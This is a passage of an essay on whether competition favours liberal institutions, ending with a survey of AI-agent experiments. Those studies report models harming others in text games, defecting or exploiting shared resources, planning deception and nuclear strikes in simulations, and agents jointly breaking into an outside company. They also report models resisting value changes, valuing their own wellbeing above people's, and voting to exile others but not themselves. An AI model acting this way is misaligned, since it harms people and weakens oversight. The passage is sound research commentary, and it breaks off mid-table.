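Carlsmith also considers whether a world of power-maximising agents would be as bleak as it sounds. They would need spacecraft, science and great intelligence, and they might be conscious if any sufficiently reflective mind is conscious. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. Land would welcome much of this. But they would still fight wars, and Carlsmith sees little reason to think they would be kind to the weak.

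### Do warlike civilisations destroy themselves?

Aggressive civilisations might also destroy themselves. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued this in 1983 in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought that other civilisations could not exist because their self-copying probes would already have reached us. Sagan and Newman answered that a civilisation devoted to conquest would not last long once it had weapons capable of destroying it, and would be gone long before it could colonise the galaxy. The civilisations that survived would have learned to live with others, so very old ones should be peaceful.

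This selection argument can work even if peaceful civilisations are rare at first. Suppose 99 out of every 100 civilisations are warlike and each has a 5% chance of destroying itself per century, while the other one is peaceful and has a 0.1% chance. After 100 centuries, fewer than 1% of the warlike civilisations survive, compared with about 90% of the peaceful ones. The peaceful share of civilisations has risen from 1% to about 60%.

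But a war can also end with one side winning. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each century that one side in a warlike civilisation conquers all the others. The conqueror has no rivals, so its risk of destruction falls to 0.1% a century as well. About one in six of the warlike civilisations will then become a singleton before it destroys itself. After 100 centuries, there will be about 17 of these singletons for every civilisation that was peaceful from the start.

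These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the chance of total conquest were much smaller, Sagan and Newman's conclusion would stand. But self-destruction selects only for an absence of war, and a conqueror achieves that by leaving nobody able to resist. From a distance, the conqueror's civilisation would look as peaceful as one whose members had agreed to respect each other's rights.

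## The historical record of liberal institutions

States with different institutions have traded, competed and fought with each other for centuries. If liberal institutions make a society richer, more peaceful or better at war, rulers with many different aims have a practical reason to adopt them. Most of the statistical research concerns democracy, because it is easier to date the introduction of elections than that of secure property rights or free speech.

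### Democracy and economic growth

Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones. But wealth might lead to democracy, or something else, such as a long history of stable government, might lead to both. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to isolate the effect of democracy by following 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only if several sources agreed, which gave them 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals.

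On average, a country's income dipped just before it became democratic. If income falls from 100 to 95 in a crisis and then returns to 100, a careless comparison will credit democracy with a recovery that was coming anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues used three methods to deal with such problems:

- They compared each country with its own past and adjusted for its income in recent years. Twenty-five years after a lasting transition, income per person was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been.
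- They used recent income to estimate how likely each country was to democratise, and gave more weight to the dictatorships that most resembled the new democracies. The gain was 20–25%.
- They used regional waves of democratisation. A country is more likely to become democratic when neighbours with a similar political history do, whatever its own economic prospects. The gain was about 25%.

A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The agreement between the methods is reassuring, but each depends on an assumption that could be wrong. The first two assume that countries with the same recent incomes had the same prospects. The third assumes that a regional wave affects a country's growth only by changing its government. The fall of communism, for example, brought elections to Eastern Europe, but it also changed who owned the factories and where they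 could sell their goods. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate the spread of democracy from regional economic shocks, but no adjustment can rule out every such influence.

Brookings' *Democracy does not cause growth* examines 38 transitions to democracy, most of them from the late twentieth century. Average annual growth per person rose from −0.44% before the transition to −0.01% afterwards. For the paper, Julia Ruiz Pozuelo and her colleagues asked 165 experts which transitions had resulted from economic turmoil. Growth improved after those transitions but not after the others, which suggests that the improvement was a recovery from the turmoil rather than an effect of democracy. The groups are small, though, and knowing how a country's economy turned out may have affected how the experts remembered its transition.

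Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, allowed the effect of democracy to differ between countries and found an average long-run gain of 10%. In an earlier VoxEU column, *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, he repeated the calculations of Acemoglu and colleagues after dropping the countries with the fewest observations, and again after dropping the last years of data. He found that the size of the gain depended on such choices.

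Even if democracy raises incomes, the gain can be hard to detect. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) randomly paired the income histories of about 180 countries since 1800 with other countries' political histories, which removed any real connection between the two. He then added an artificial gain to the democratic years and checked how often the most common statistical method detected it. The gain had to be about 16% for the method to detect it four times out of five. With data on only 75 countries, it had to be about 24%.

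A method that misses small effects also exaggerates the ones it finds. In Doucette's full sample, an estimate has to reach roughly 10% to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 5%, every significant positive estimate would be at least double the true gain. Doucette also produced 2,400 estimates by varying the choices researchers usually make, and they averaged 9%. He did not test the more elaborate methods of Acemoglu and colleagues, so he has not refuted their result. But a modest gain now looks more likely than a large one.

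None of this work tests liberal institutions as a whole. The measure that Acemoglu and colleagues used mostly reflects competitive elections and limits on the executive, and in 2010 it counted Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan as democracies. Institutions can also benefit a country on average without benefiting the person who decides how to govern it. A dictator who keeps 30% of a national income of 100 has 30. If democracy raised the total to 120 but left him with 1%, he would have 1.2. He could therefore accept every estimate above and still have a reason to cancel the election.

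### Peace between democracies

Kant predicted that republics would be slow to go to war. In 1983, the political scientist Michael Doyle listed the liberal states of the previous two centuries and found no war between any two that were securely established. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace. Liberal states had often fought non-liberal states, however, and several had conquered empires.

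To test whether democracies rarely fight each other, researchers usually check whether each pair of countries fought in each year. War is so rare that a lack of wars may mean little. If any two countries have a one in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, whatever their governments are like, there is a 61% chance of no war over 500 such pair-years and a less than 1% chance of none over 5,000. There were few democracies before 1914, and Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa reported in 1995 that democratic pairs had not been significantly more peaceful in that period. They suggested that after 1945, a common fear of the Soviet Union had kept democracies at peace with one another.

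That fear ended with the Cold War, but the peace largely continued, though critics often cite the fighting in 1999 between India and Pakistan, when both had elected governments. Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that capitalism was the real cause of the peace, because countries with open financial markets have more to lose from war and other ways to compete. In his statistics, democracy no longer mattered once he accounted for markets and shared interests. Allan Dafoe re-examined this work in 2011 and traced the result to missing observations, including some communist countries, and to the way Gartzke adjusted for time and region.

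Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that, to explain the whole pattern of peace, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries. This makes a coincidence very unlikely. It doesn't identify which feature of democracies keeps the peace, because elections, trade, alliances and habits of compromise tend to occur together, and nobody can assign governments to countries at random.

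Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American volunteers whether to bomb a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomised whether it was described as a democracy. Support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. The volunteers saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one. They did not expect the attack to be more expensive or more likely to fail. So to some extent they valued peace with other democracies and were not just calculating how war would harm them. But the experiment measured opinions about an imaginary country, and governments can act without asking the public. The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, largely in secret.

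Whatever its cause, this peace holds only among democracies. A state that wants its benefits has to convince democracies that it is one of them, and states outside the group can still expect to be attacked.

### Winning wars

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars between states since 1816 in *Democracies at War* (2002). Democracies won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those in which they were the target, while dictatorships won 60% and 34%. Reiter and Stam argued that democracies win more often because elected leaders, who expect to lose office if they lose a war, start only wars they are likely to win, and because soldiers from democracies fight with more initiative.

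If democracies win a larger share of their wars mostly because they choose them carefully, their record doesn't show that they are stronger. Suppose two equally powerful states each have ten chances to start a war. In five of them the chance of victory is 90%, and in the other five it is 50%. A cautious state that fights only the first five will win 90% of its wars on average, or 4.5 victories. A reckless state that fights all ten will win only 70% on average, but that amounts to seven victories. Whether the reckless state ends up better off depends on how much it loses in its defeats.

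Michael Desch argued in 2002 that the type of government hardly affects who wins a war. He pointed out that many democratic victories were won by much stronger countries, or by alliances that included dictatorships. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land against Nazi Germany, yet the Second World War counts as a victory for the democracies on its side. Reiter and Stam replied that their statistics already allowed for each side's military strength. In 2009, Alexander Downes repeated their analysis but included wars that ended in a draw, and separated countries that joined a war later from those in it from the start. With these changes, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win.

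The 93% comes from about fifteen wars, so reclassifying a few of them makes a large difference. The safest conclusion is that democracy has not been a serious handicap in war, though many people in the 1930s thought it was.

### Authoritarian industrial states

Several dictatorships have industrialised quickly. The Soviet Union turned a mostly rural country into a military superpower within a few decades and put the first person in space. South Korea and Taiwan grew rapidly under authoritarian governments before they became democratic. China's official figures show growth of more than 9% a year for about three decades after 1978. Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about a third. China's record would still be remarkable after a correction of that size.

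China achieved this with markets, private firms and foreign investment, but without competitive elections or an independent press. The Soviet Union, which mostly did without markets, stagnated and collapsed. This comparison suggests that a modern economy needs markets more than it needs elections. A ruler who wants only wealth and power may therefore be able to adopt the liberal institutions that help him without those that limit him.

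Dictatorships have also produced the worst economic disasters. During China's Great Leap Forward, a famine killed tens of millions while officials reported record harvests. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. An effective ruler would presumably want to avoid famines, but he can't easily let people report his mistakes without also letting them organise against him.

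The historian Azar Gat has argued that Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost mainly because they were too small, and that the size of the United States decided the outcome more than its political system did. If he is right, their defeat does not show that such regimes are bound to lose. If we count the two world wars and the Cold War as three liberal victories, a side with an even chance each time would win all three one time in eight. The three outcomes were not independent either, because the United States was on the winning side in all of them.

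Carlsmith made a similar point in his July 2025 talk. People tell him that liberal economies and governments have proved the most competitive, but their evidence covers about a hundred years. He called that "a little underpowered" as a study of possible political strategies. An untried arrangement might be more competitive and much less pleasant. The few arrangements that states have tried also had to work with human beings, who need food and sleep and can refuse to obey.

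### The case for liberalism in the far future

Goldstein and Salib are more confident that liberal institutions would keep working under new conditions. In *Liberalism Forever*, they ask whether AI or the settlement of space would undermine the standard arguments for markets and democracy.

Goldstein and Salib argue that markets bring out knowledge that people can't put into words. A baker may be unable to say what a better oven is worth to her, but she reveals something about it when she buys one or decides not to. They accept that AI could help a central planner combine such information, but doubt that it could replace buying and selling, because some of the information doesn't exist until people face real prices and choose.

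Markets also allocate goods. According to a standard theorem in economics, a competitive market under ideal conditions reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Real markets fall short because of monopolies, pollution and the difficulty of making deals, but Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make fraud easier to detect and contracts cheaper to negotiate and enforce. Even an ideal market can produce an unfair outcome, since an economy in which one person owns everything can meet the theorem's standard. Goldstein and Salib therefore rely on democratic governments to redistribute wealth.

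Their third argument is that competition rewards invention. Some writers on the far future expect trade to end once every galaxy has an owner, because two owners who each want as much matter as possible would have nothing to exchange. Goldstein and Salib reply that one civilisation could specialise in spacecraft engines and another in computers, and that each would then get more out of its own territory by trading.

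They are also less worried than many that whoever reaches a region of space first will keep it forever. They point to Standard Oil, which dominated its industry until competitors and the courts ended its dominance. The comparison assumes that the settlers would still be subject to a court. American judges could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it had no army, but settlers who controlled a galaxy might have a very large one.

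Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy depends partly on what leaders have to do to stay in office. Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend. She can give it to her supporters in cash or build roads worth 2 to every citizen. If she needs only 10 supporters, cash gives each of them 100, so she bribes them. If she needs 600, cash gives each of them less than 2, so she builds the roads. Leaders who need many supporters therefore tend to provide things that benefit everybody, such as roads and schools. The argument doesn't assume that leaders are public-spirited, and they see no reason why it would fail in a much larger society.

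Democracy can also solve a commitment problem between rich and poor. When a revolution seems likely, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more credible, because the rich would need a coup or a constitutional change to take the vote away. If new weapons let small groups do great damage, leaders may have even more reason to make such promises.

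Voters can also remove a bad government without knowing which policies would be best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because the range of possible policies will be wider and a dictator might live for a very long time. They concede that another argument for democracy, that large electorates may now make better judgements than individuals, will become weaker if technology makes individuals' predictions very accurate.

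Some institutions would have to change. If every AI had a vote and anyone could copy an AI, whoever bought the most computers could control the election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that merely follow their owners' wishes, or limiting AIs' share of the vote. They think markets need less adjustment, though AIs with goals of their own would need legal rights and duties.

This evidence concerns which institutions lead to the best results for society, and it does not imply that every effective agent would choose them. Goldstein and Salib compare a liberal future certain to achieve 45% of the best possible value with a plan by a few well-meaning people to seize power. The plan would achieve 50% if it worked but has only a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 10%, far below the liberal future's 45%.

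The conspirators, however, may value a world under their own rule at 100, a liberal one at 10 and failure at 0. A plan with a 20% chance of success is then worth 20 to them, more than the 10 they get from a liberal world, so they will attempt it. A society can prevent this by making failure worse for them or success less likely, which takes police, courts and loyal soldiers.

### States that needed their people

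*Liberalism Forever* compares today's pessimists about AI with Karl Marx, who saw that industry was concentrating wealth and predicted a crisis. Wages rose instead, and democracies built welfare states. But the workers who won these gains had bargaining power, because factories and armies could not run without them.

If this is why liberal institutions spread, they could decline once states no longer need their people. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) starts by pointing out how recent these institutions are. States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred years. Democracy in some ancient Greek cities lasted about as long as modern democracy has so far, and then disappeared.

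Garfinkel draws on the work of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain the modern rise of democracy. A landowner in a farming society has much to fear from voters, because they can divide up his land and farm it without him. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner benefits from schools that train his workers. He also has more to fear from refusing reform, since workers in cities can organise strikes, and governments that need mass armies have to arm those workers.

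Automation could remove an elite's reason to accept democracy. Suppose an elite has an income of 100, and democracy would take 30 of it in taxes. If the elite refuses reform, strikes will cost it 20, and there is a 20% chance that a revolution will take the remaining 80. Its expected loss from refusing is 20 + (0.2 × 80) = 36, which is more than 30, so it does better to accept democracy. Now suppose that machines do all the work and most of the policing. Strikes cost the elite nothing, and the chance of a revolution falls to 2%. Refusing now has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the elite keeps its power.

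Garfinkel gives reasons to doubt his own conclusion. An extremely rich elite might not mind losing half its wealth, and a democracy could use automation to protect its elections from interference. Assuming people still exist and govern themselves in a thousand years, he first estimated an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of them will live in democracies, then later lowered it to 65%. One reader objected that humans lived in fairly equal foraging bands for most of their history, so dictatorship might be the exception. Archaeologists disagree about how equal those bands were. In any case, the objection supports Garfinkel's broader point that the way people make their living affects how they are governed.

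Liberal institutions may depend on military technology as much as on labour. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues argue in *Anarchy as Architect* that military technology has repeatedly changed how much rulers needed ordinary people. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of people, which gave them more influence. Armoured knights concentrated power again, until cheap firearms made mass armies decisive. Most modern democracies developed in the age of mass armies. This history fits the theory well, but the theory leaves a lot out, since mass armies also served Napoleon, Hitler and Stalin. A ruler who needs soldiers has a reason to keep them loyal, but he may find that easier to do with propaganda than with elections.

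Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that as AIs take over more of the work, businesses and governments will depend less on people and so have less reason to serve them, even if no AI rebels. Taxes on AI profits could keep people fed, but a state funded by those taxes would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Kulveit and colleagues also expect markets to respond more to AIs and less to people as AIs control more of the money.

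Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution would leave people with money to spend, so businesses would still compete to please them. They also reject the comparison with oil states whose governments can ignore their citizens, because those governments own the oil and sell it abroad. If citizens owned the AIs, the government would still depend on their taxes, and they could shut down production in protest. Norway has become rich from oil and remains democratic. Even if one company owned all the AIs, voters could elect a government that would redistribute the company's wealth.

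This reply depends on the government continuing to obey voters. If a majority can confiscate a company's AIs, so can a ruler who controls the police, regardless of the company's legal title. Ownership gives citizens bargaining power only while somebody enforces it, and until now the enforcers have been people, who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has kept employing and taxing its people since. Its experience suggests that a well-established democracy can survive a windfall, but it doesn't show how one would fare if it no longer needed anyone's work.

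Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams* that modern democracy arose from an unusual set of conditions that may not last, and that it is already weakening in some places. In *AI and democracy*, Boix worries most about poorer countries. If automation lets companies move production back to rich countries, poorer ones may lose the factories that helped create stable democracies elsewhere, while their governments become better at watching and repressing people.

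People may keep some of their bargaining power by choosing which technologies to develop. Encryption lets people keep secrets from those with more power, and small AI systems that run on people's own computers would make them less dependent on a few companies. But a government that can't break the encryption can still arrest whoever knows the password. Encryption also protects the secrets of people who abuse others. These tools make repression harder, but they don't give rulers a reason to care what people want, which the need for workers and soldiers did.

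## Experiments with AI agents

Every state in the historical record depended on people. AI systems provide evidence about a different kind of agent. Researchers can put them in a game, change their instructions and compare stronger systems with weaker ones. Most of the systems in these experiments are large language models, programs trained on a vast body of human writing to continue a text. Developers then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm.

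### Points and morals in text adventures

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. It contains 134 text adventures, with more than half a million scenes, in which the player chooses what to do next and earns points for reaching the game's goals. Pan and colleagues had a language model label the scenes for harms such as lying and stealing, so they could measure both an agent's points and the harm it did to earn them.

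Pan and colleagues compared language models such as GPT-4 with agents that had learned by trial and error to score as many points as possible. The agents trained for points tended to act as if the ends justified the means. Instructing language models to behave morally reduced the harm they did, but usually lost them some points. The researchers concluded that pursuing reward conflicted somewhat with behaving ethically, but that designers could build agents that did better on both.

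The strength of the tension depends on who wrote the games. If a writer gives 10 points for robbing a merchant and 5 for trading with him, robbery is the more effective choice, but another writer could reverse the numbers. The benchmark can therefore measure whether an agent will do harm when harm is the more effective choice, but not how often that is the case outside the games.

### Sharing a lake

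In GovSim, the rewards depend on how much the agents take from a shared resource and how it regrows. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of the same model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. Two other versions, one set in a pasture and one on a river, use the same arithmetic.

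If each agent takes 10 tons of fish a month, the lake stays full and each catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more. Even wholly selfish agents therefore have a strong reason to prevent a collapse, but most models failed to. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs of each version. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Most of the smaller models never made the resource last twelve months and often used it up in the first.

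The stronger models cooperated more, apparently because they were better at anticipating consequences. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. Groups lasted longer when the instructions asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This resembles moral reasoning, but the wording in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also includes the largest catch that would not shrink the stock, so the prompt may have helped mainly because agents no longer had to calculate that limit.

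Foresight alone doesn't make restraint the best choice for each agent, because an agent that expects the group to be forgiving has a reason to exploit it. Suppose one agent takes 30 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 30 tons, which double to 60. If all five then take 2 tons instead of 10 for a month, the lake refills. The greedy agent gains 20 tons and gives up 8, so it ends up 12 ahead, while each of the others loses 8.

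Piatti and colleagues tested a milder case by adding a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and instructing it to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3% of runs, and a measure of equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Models trained to reason

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less in a different game. This is the opposite of what we would expect if foresight explains success in GovSim. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and everyone in the group gets an equal share. In a group of seven, a token in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but only about 0.23 to its contributor.

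Each round, agents also choose between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that doesn't. Members of the first group receive 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent adds one token to another member's payoff or takes three away. If nobody rewards or punishes, each member gets 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

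| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. The reasoning models were more selfish than the ordinary ones, but their selfishness was ineffective. Groups of o1-mini agents earned slightly less than they would have if everyone had joined the group with sanctions and then done nothing. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less, perhaps because it used punishment more, and each punishment removes four tokens from the group.

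Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal, so a low payoff doesn't prove that a model failed to achieve its aim. The reasoning models also differed from the others in more than their reasoning, so the results don't establish that reasoning corrupted them. They are still evidence against the idea that training a model to reason makes it cooperative.

### Cooperation that follows the incentives

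A clearer test gives the models a goal and then changes which behaviour serves it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) repeated Axelrod's tournaments with language models among the players, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the standard design, each tournament began with 24 players, two for each of ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, and two for each of two language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score and gave them the chance that the match would end after each round. The tournament had five phases, and successful strategies gained copies from one phase to the next.

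A 10% chance of ending gives the next round a weight of 0.9, a 25% chance gives it 0.75, and a 75% chance gives it 0.25. Only the last weight is below 0.5, the threshold for these payoffs, so a player who cares only about its score can have good reason to cooperate in the first two conditions but should cheat in the third.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
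|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the norm only as long as it benefited from doing so. In the 75% tournament, its population grew from 2 to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out before the third phase. GPT-4o mini may have kept cooperating because training had given it a lasting preference for cooperation, or because it failed to detect that the game had changed.

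Greater capability seems to have made Gemini more cooperative when cooperation was useful. In the 10% tournament, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated on only 63% of its moves. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once and did not test the older models in the shortest games, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The players in these tournaments could retaliate against whoever had cheated them. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups in which each agent sees only how many others cooperated in the last round. They asked three models to write strategies for three group games and then turn the strategies into code. In some prompts they asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and in others they asked for a selfish one.

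The same models produced cooperative or selfish strategies depending on their instructions. In a common-pot game, strategies by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated 67% of the time under the collective instructions and 9% under the selfish ones. Those by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% and 8% of the time. We would expect this if the orthogonality thesis were true, but developers had trained these models to follow instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave without any.

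Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

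In groups of 64, selfish attitudes came to dominate all three games. In the common pot game, for example, contributions double before the group divides them, so a contributor gets back half of each token in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Cooperation can also spread more easily when groups are small. If half the users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will be entirely collective, and others may copy their success. An entirely collective group of 64 would practically never form by chance.

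This need not conflict with Stewart and Plotkin's finding that larger populations favour generosity, because their players always met in pairs, however large the population was. A generous player could therefore respond to the person who had cheated. Competition is much less likely to reward cooperation when agents can't tell who is exploiting them. Willis and colleagues suggest reputations and communication as possible remedies.

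### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides made nuclear threats in 95% of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

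In Fearon's bargaining model, a side that expects to lose should usually give something up to avoid a war. The refusal to concede anything therefore looks like poor strategy, but the game may have encouraged it. Some scenarios included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect. Every game also had a winner, even if both sides had used nuclear weapons, so counting victories doesn't measure the losses on both sides.

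GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with and without a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. A known last turn removes the threat of later retaliation, which may explain some of the change. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

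It is hard to infer the models' values from these games because the models were playing national leaders whose personalities Payne had specified, and their choices may reflect those roles. The results do show that models trained to be helpful and harmless can plan deception and nuclear attacks when a role calls for it. A developer who had seen only the games without deadlines could have mistaken GPT-5.2's restraint for a fixed value.

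### Agents that write their own laws

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing a game's rules while keeping the same agents and payoffs altered results about as much as large differences between model families did. Other researchers have begun to let agents make the rules.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added a legislature to the GovSim lake. Five agents can propose laws as short computer programs, test them and pass them by majority vote. The laws can limit catches, impose fines, move money between agents or exile a member. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month. If it falls short and its savings can't cover the difference, it drops out for good. Rehm ran each condition 40 times, using eight models.

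When the lake could support everyone, groups that made their own laws lasted the full twelve months without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups without laws. The difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons. In another version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. Groups with laws then avoided starvation in 2.5% of runs, and groups without laws never did.

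Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. When a test of an exile law showed which member it would remove, the law passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for limits on catches. When one agent was in charge, every exile law passed, but groups still avoided starvation in only 15% of runs. Extra time to reason and a well-stocked treasury each raised that figure to 27.5%. Every successful group with extra reasoning time removed someone, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members, because they could pass laws to share the money.

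Agents were reluctant to exile others partly to protect themselves, though their reluctance might look like respect for individual rights. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the bill would remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen itself. Votes also depended on how a law was presented. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time if it named someone immediately and 55% of the time if the removal would happen in a future crisis. Rehm also found that a single sentence of framing could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, which suggests that a commitment this easily changed is a poor basis for a constitution.

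Rehm's software supplied the vote, so the agents did not invent majority rule. It is also unclear whether kinder leaders would govern more successfully. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive, possibly because they could pressure others into contributing.

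Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave them much more freedom. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents there and counted nearly 100,000 mentions of governance and about as many of the economy. The agents also founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with its own scriptures. The paper describes this as the spontaneous growth of institutions within days, but agents can discuss government much more easily than they can set one up. Language models are trained on many online discussions of politics, and the paper leaves open whether the agents shared beliefs or were reproducing patterns from their training data.

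Agents can cooperate well with one another and still violate an outsider's property. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident, in which many AI agents worked together to break into an outside company's systems.

### Do models' preferences converge?

Games measure what models do under particular rules. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and repeated this for many pairs drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because a model may answer the same question differently at different times, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

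P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the size of the difference into a probability. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the model will choose x about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A less than 1% of the time. Preferences also became more alike as capability increased, which is close to what we would expect if intelligence led minds to the same values. On 150 American policy proposals, most models clustered together and leaned left. More capable models generally disliked outcomes that would give an AI power by force more strongly. Models moderately liked other kinds of personal power, and this didn't change with capability.

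Not all of these values are reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models' choices also showed stronger opposition to having their values changed, much as Bostrom's account of goal-content integrity predicts. Giving left-leaning answers about American policy is different from supporting liberal institutions in general, which many people on the right also do.

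Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently, so some of the apparent convergence could come from clearer measurement of values the models already shared. If two models have identical values but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise, those utilities will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to about 0.9, although neither model's values have changed.

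### Shared values or shared training?

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the convergence is overlapping training data. Models that learn from the same books and websites may absorb the same attitudes along with the same facts. This is harder to rule out because the paper measures capability with an exam on human knowledge, and a model that scores higher has probably learned more from human writing in general, including its politics. Developers then train their models as similar polite assistants, which should make them even more alike.

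The same problem affects evidence of ruthlessness. Language models' training data includes writing about prisoner's dilemmas, overfishing and the Cold War. A model that cheats in the last round may have worked out that cheating is to its advantage, or it may be repeating what players do in textbooks. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the length of the game and adding unfamiliar opponents makes memorised answers less useful. This is reasonable evidence that the models adapt, but it can't show which values they would have had without human writing.

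A better comparison would vary training and capability separately. Researchers could take models at several levels of capability and train copies of each to have different final goals, such as benefiting the group, benefiting only themselves, or something arbitrary like making paperclips. Researchers would check that the copies at each level were equally good at unrelated tasks, then have them play the same games. In some games, the other players would discover any cheating and could punish it, while in the rest a player could cheat without risk.

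If capability tends to make agents cooperative, the selfish copies should behave more like the group-minded ones as capability rises:

| If greater capability changes… | Gap when others can punish cheating | Gap when cheating is safe |
|---|---|---|
| neither conduct nor values | stays | stays |
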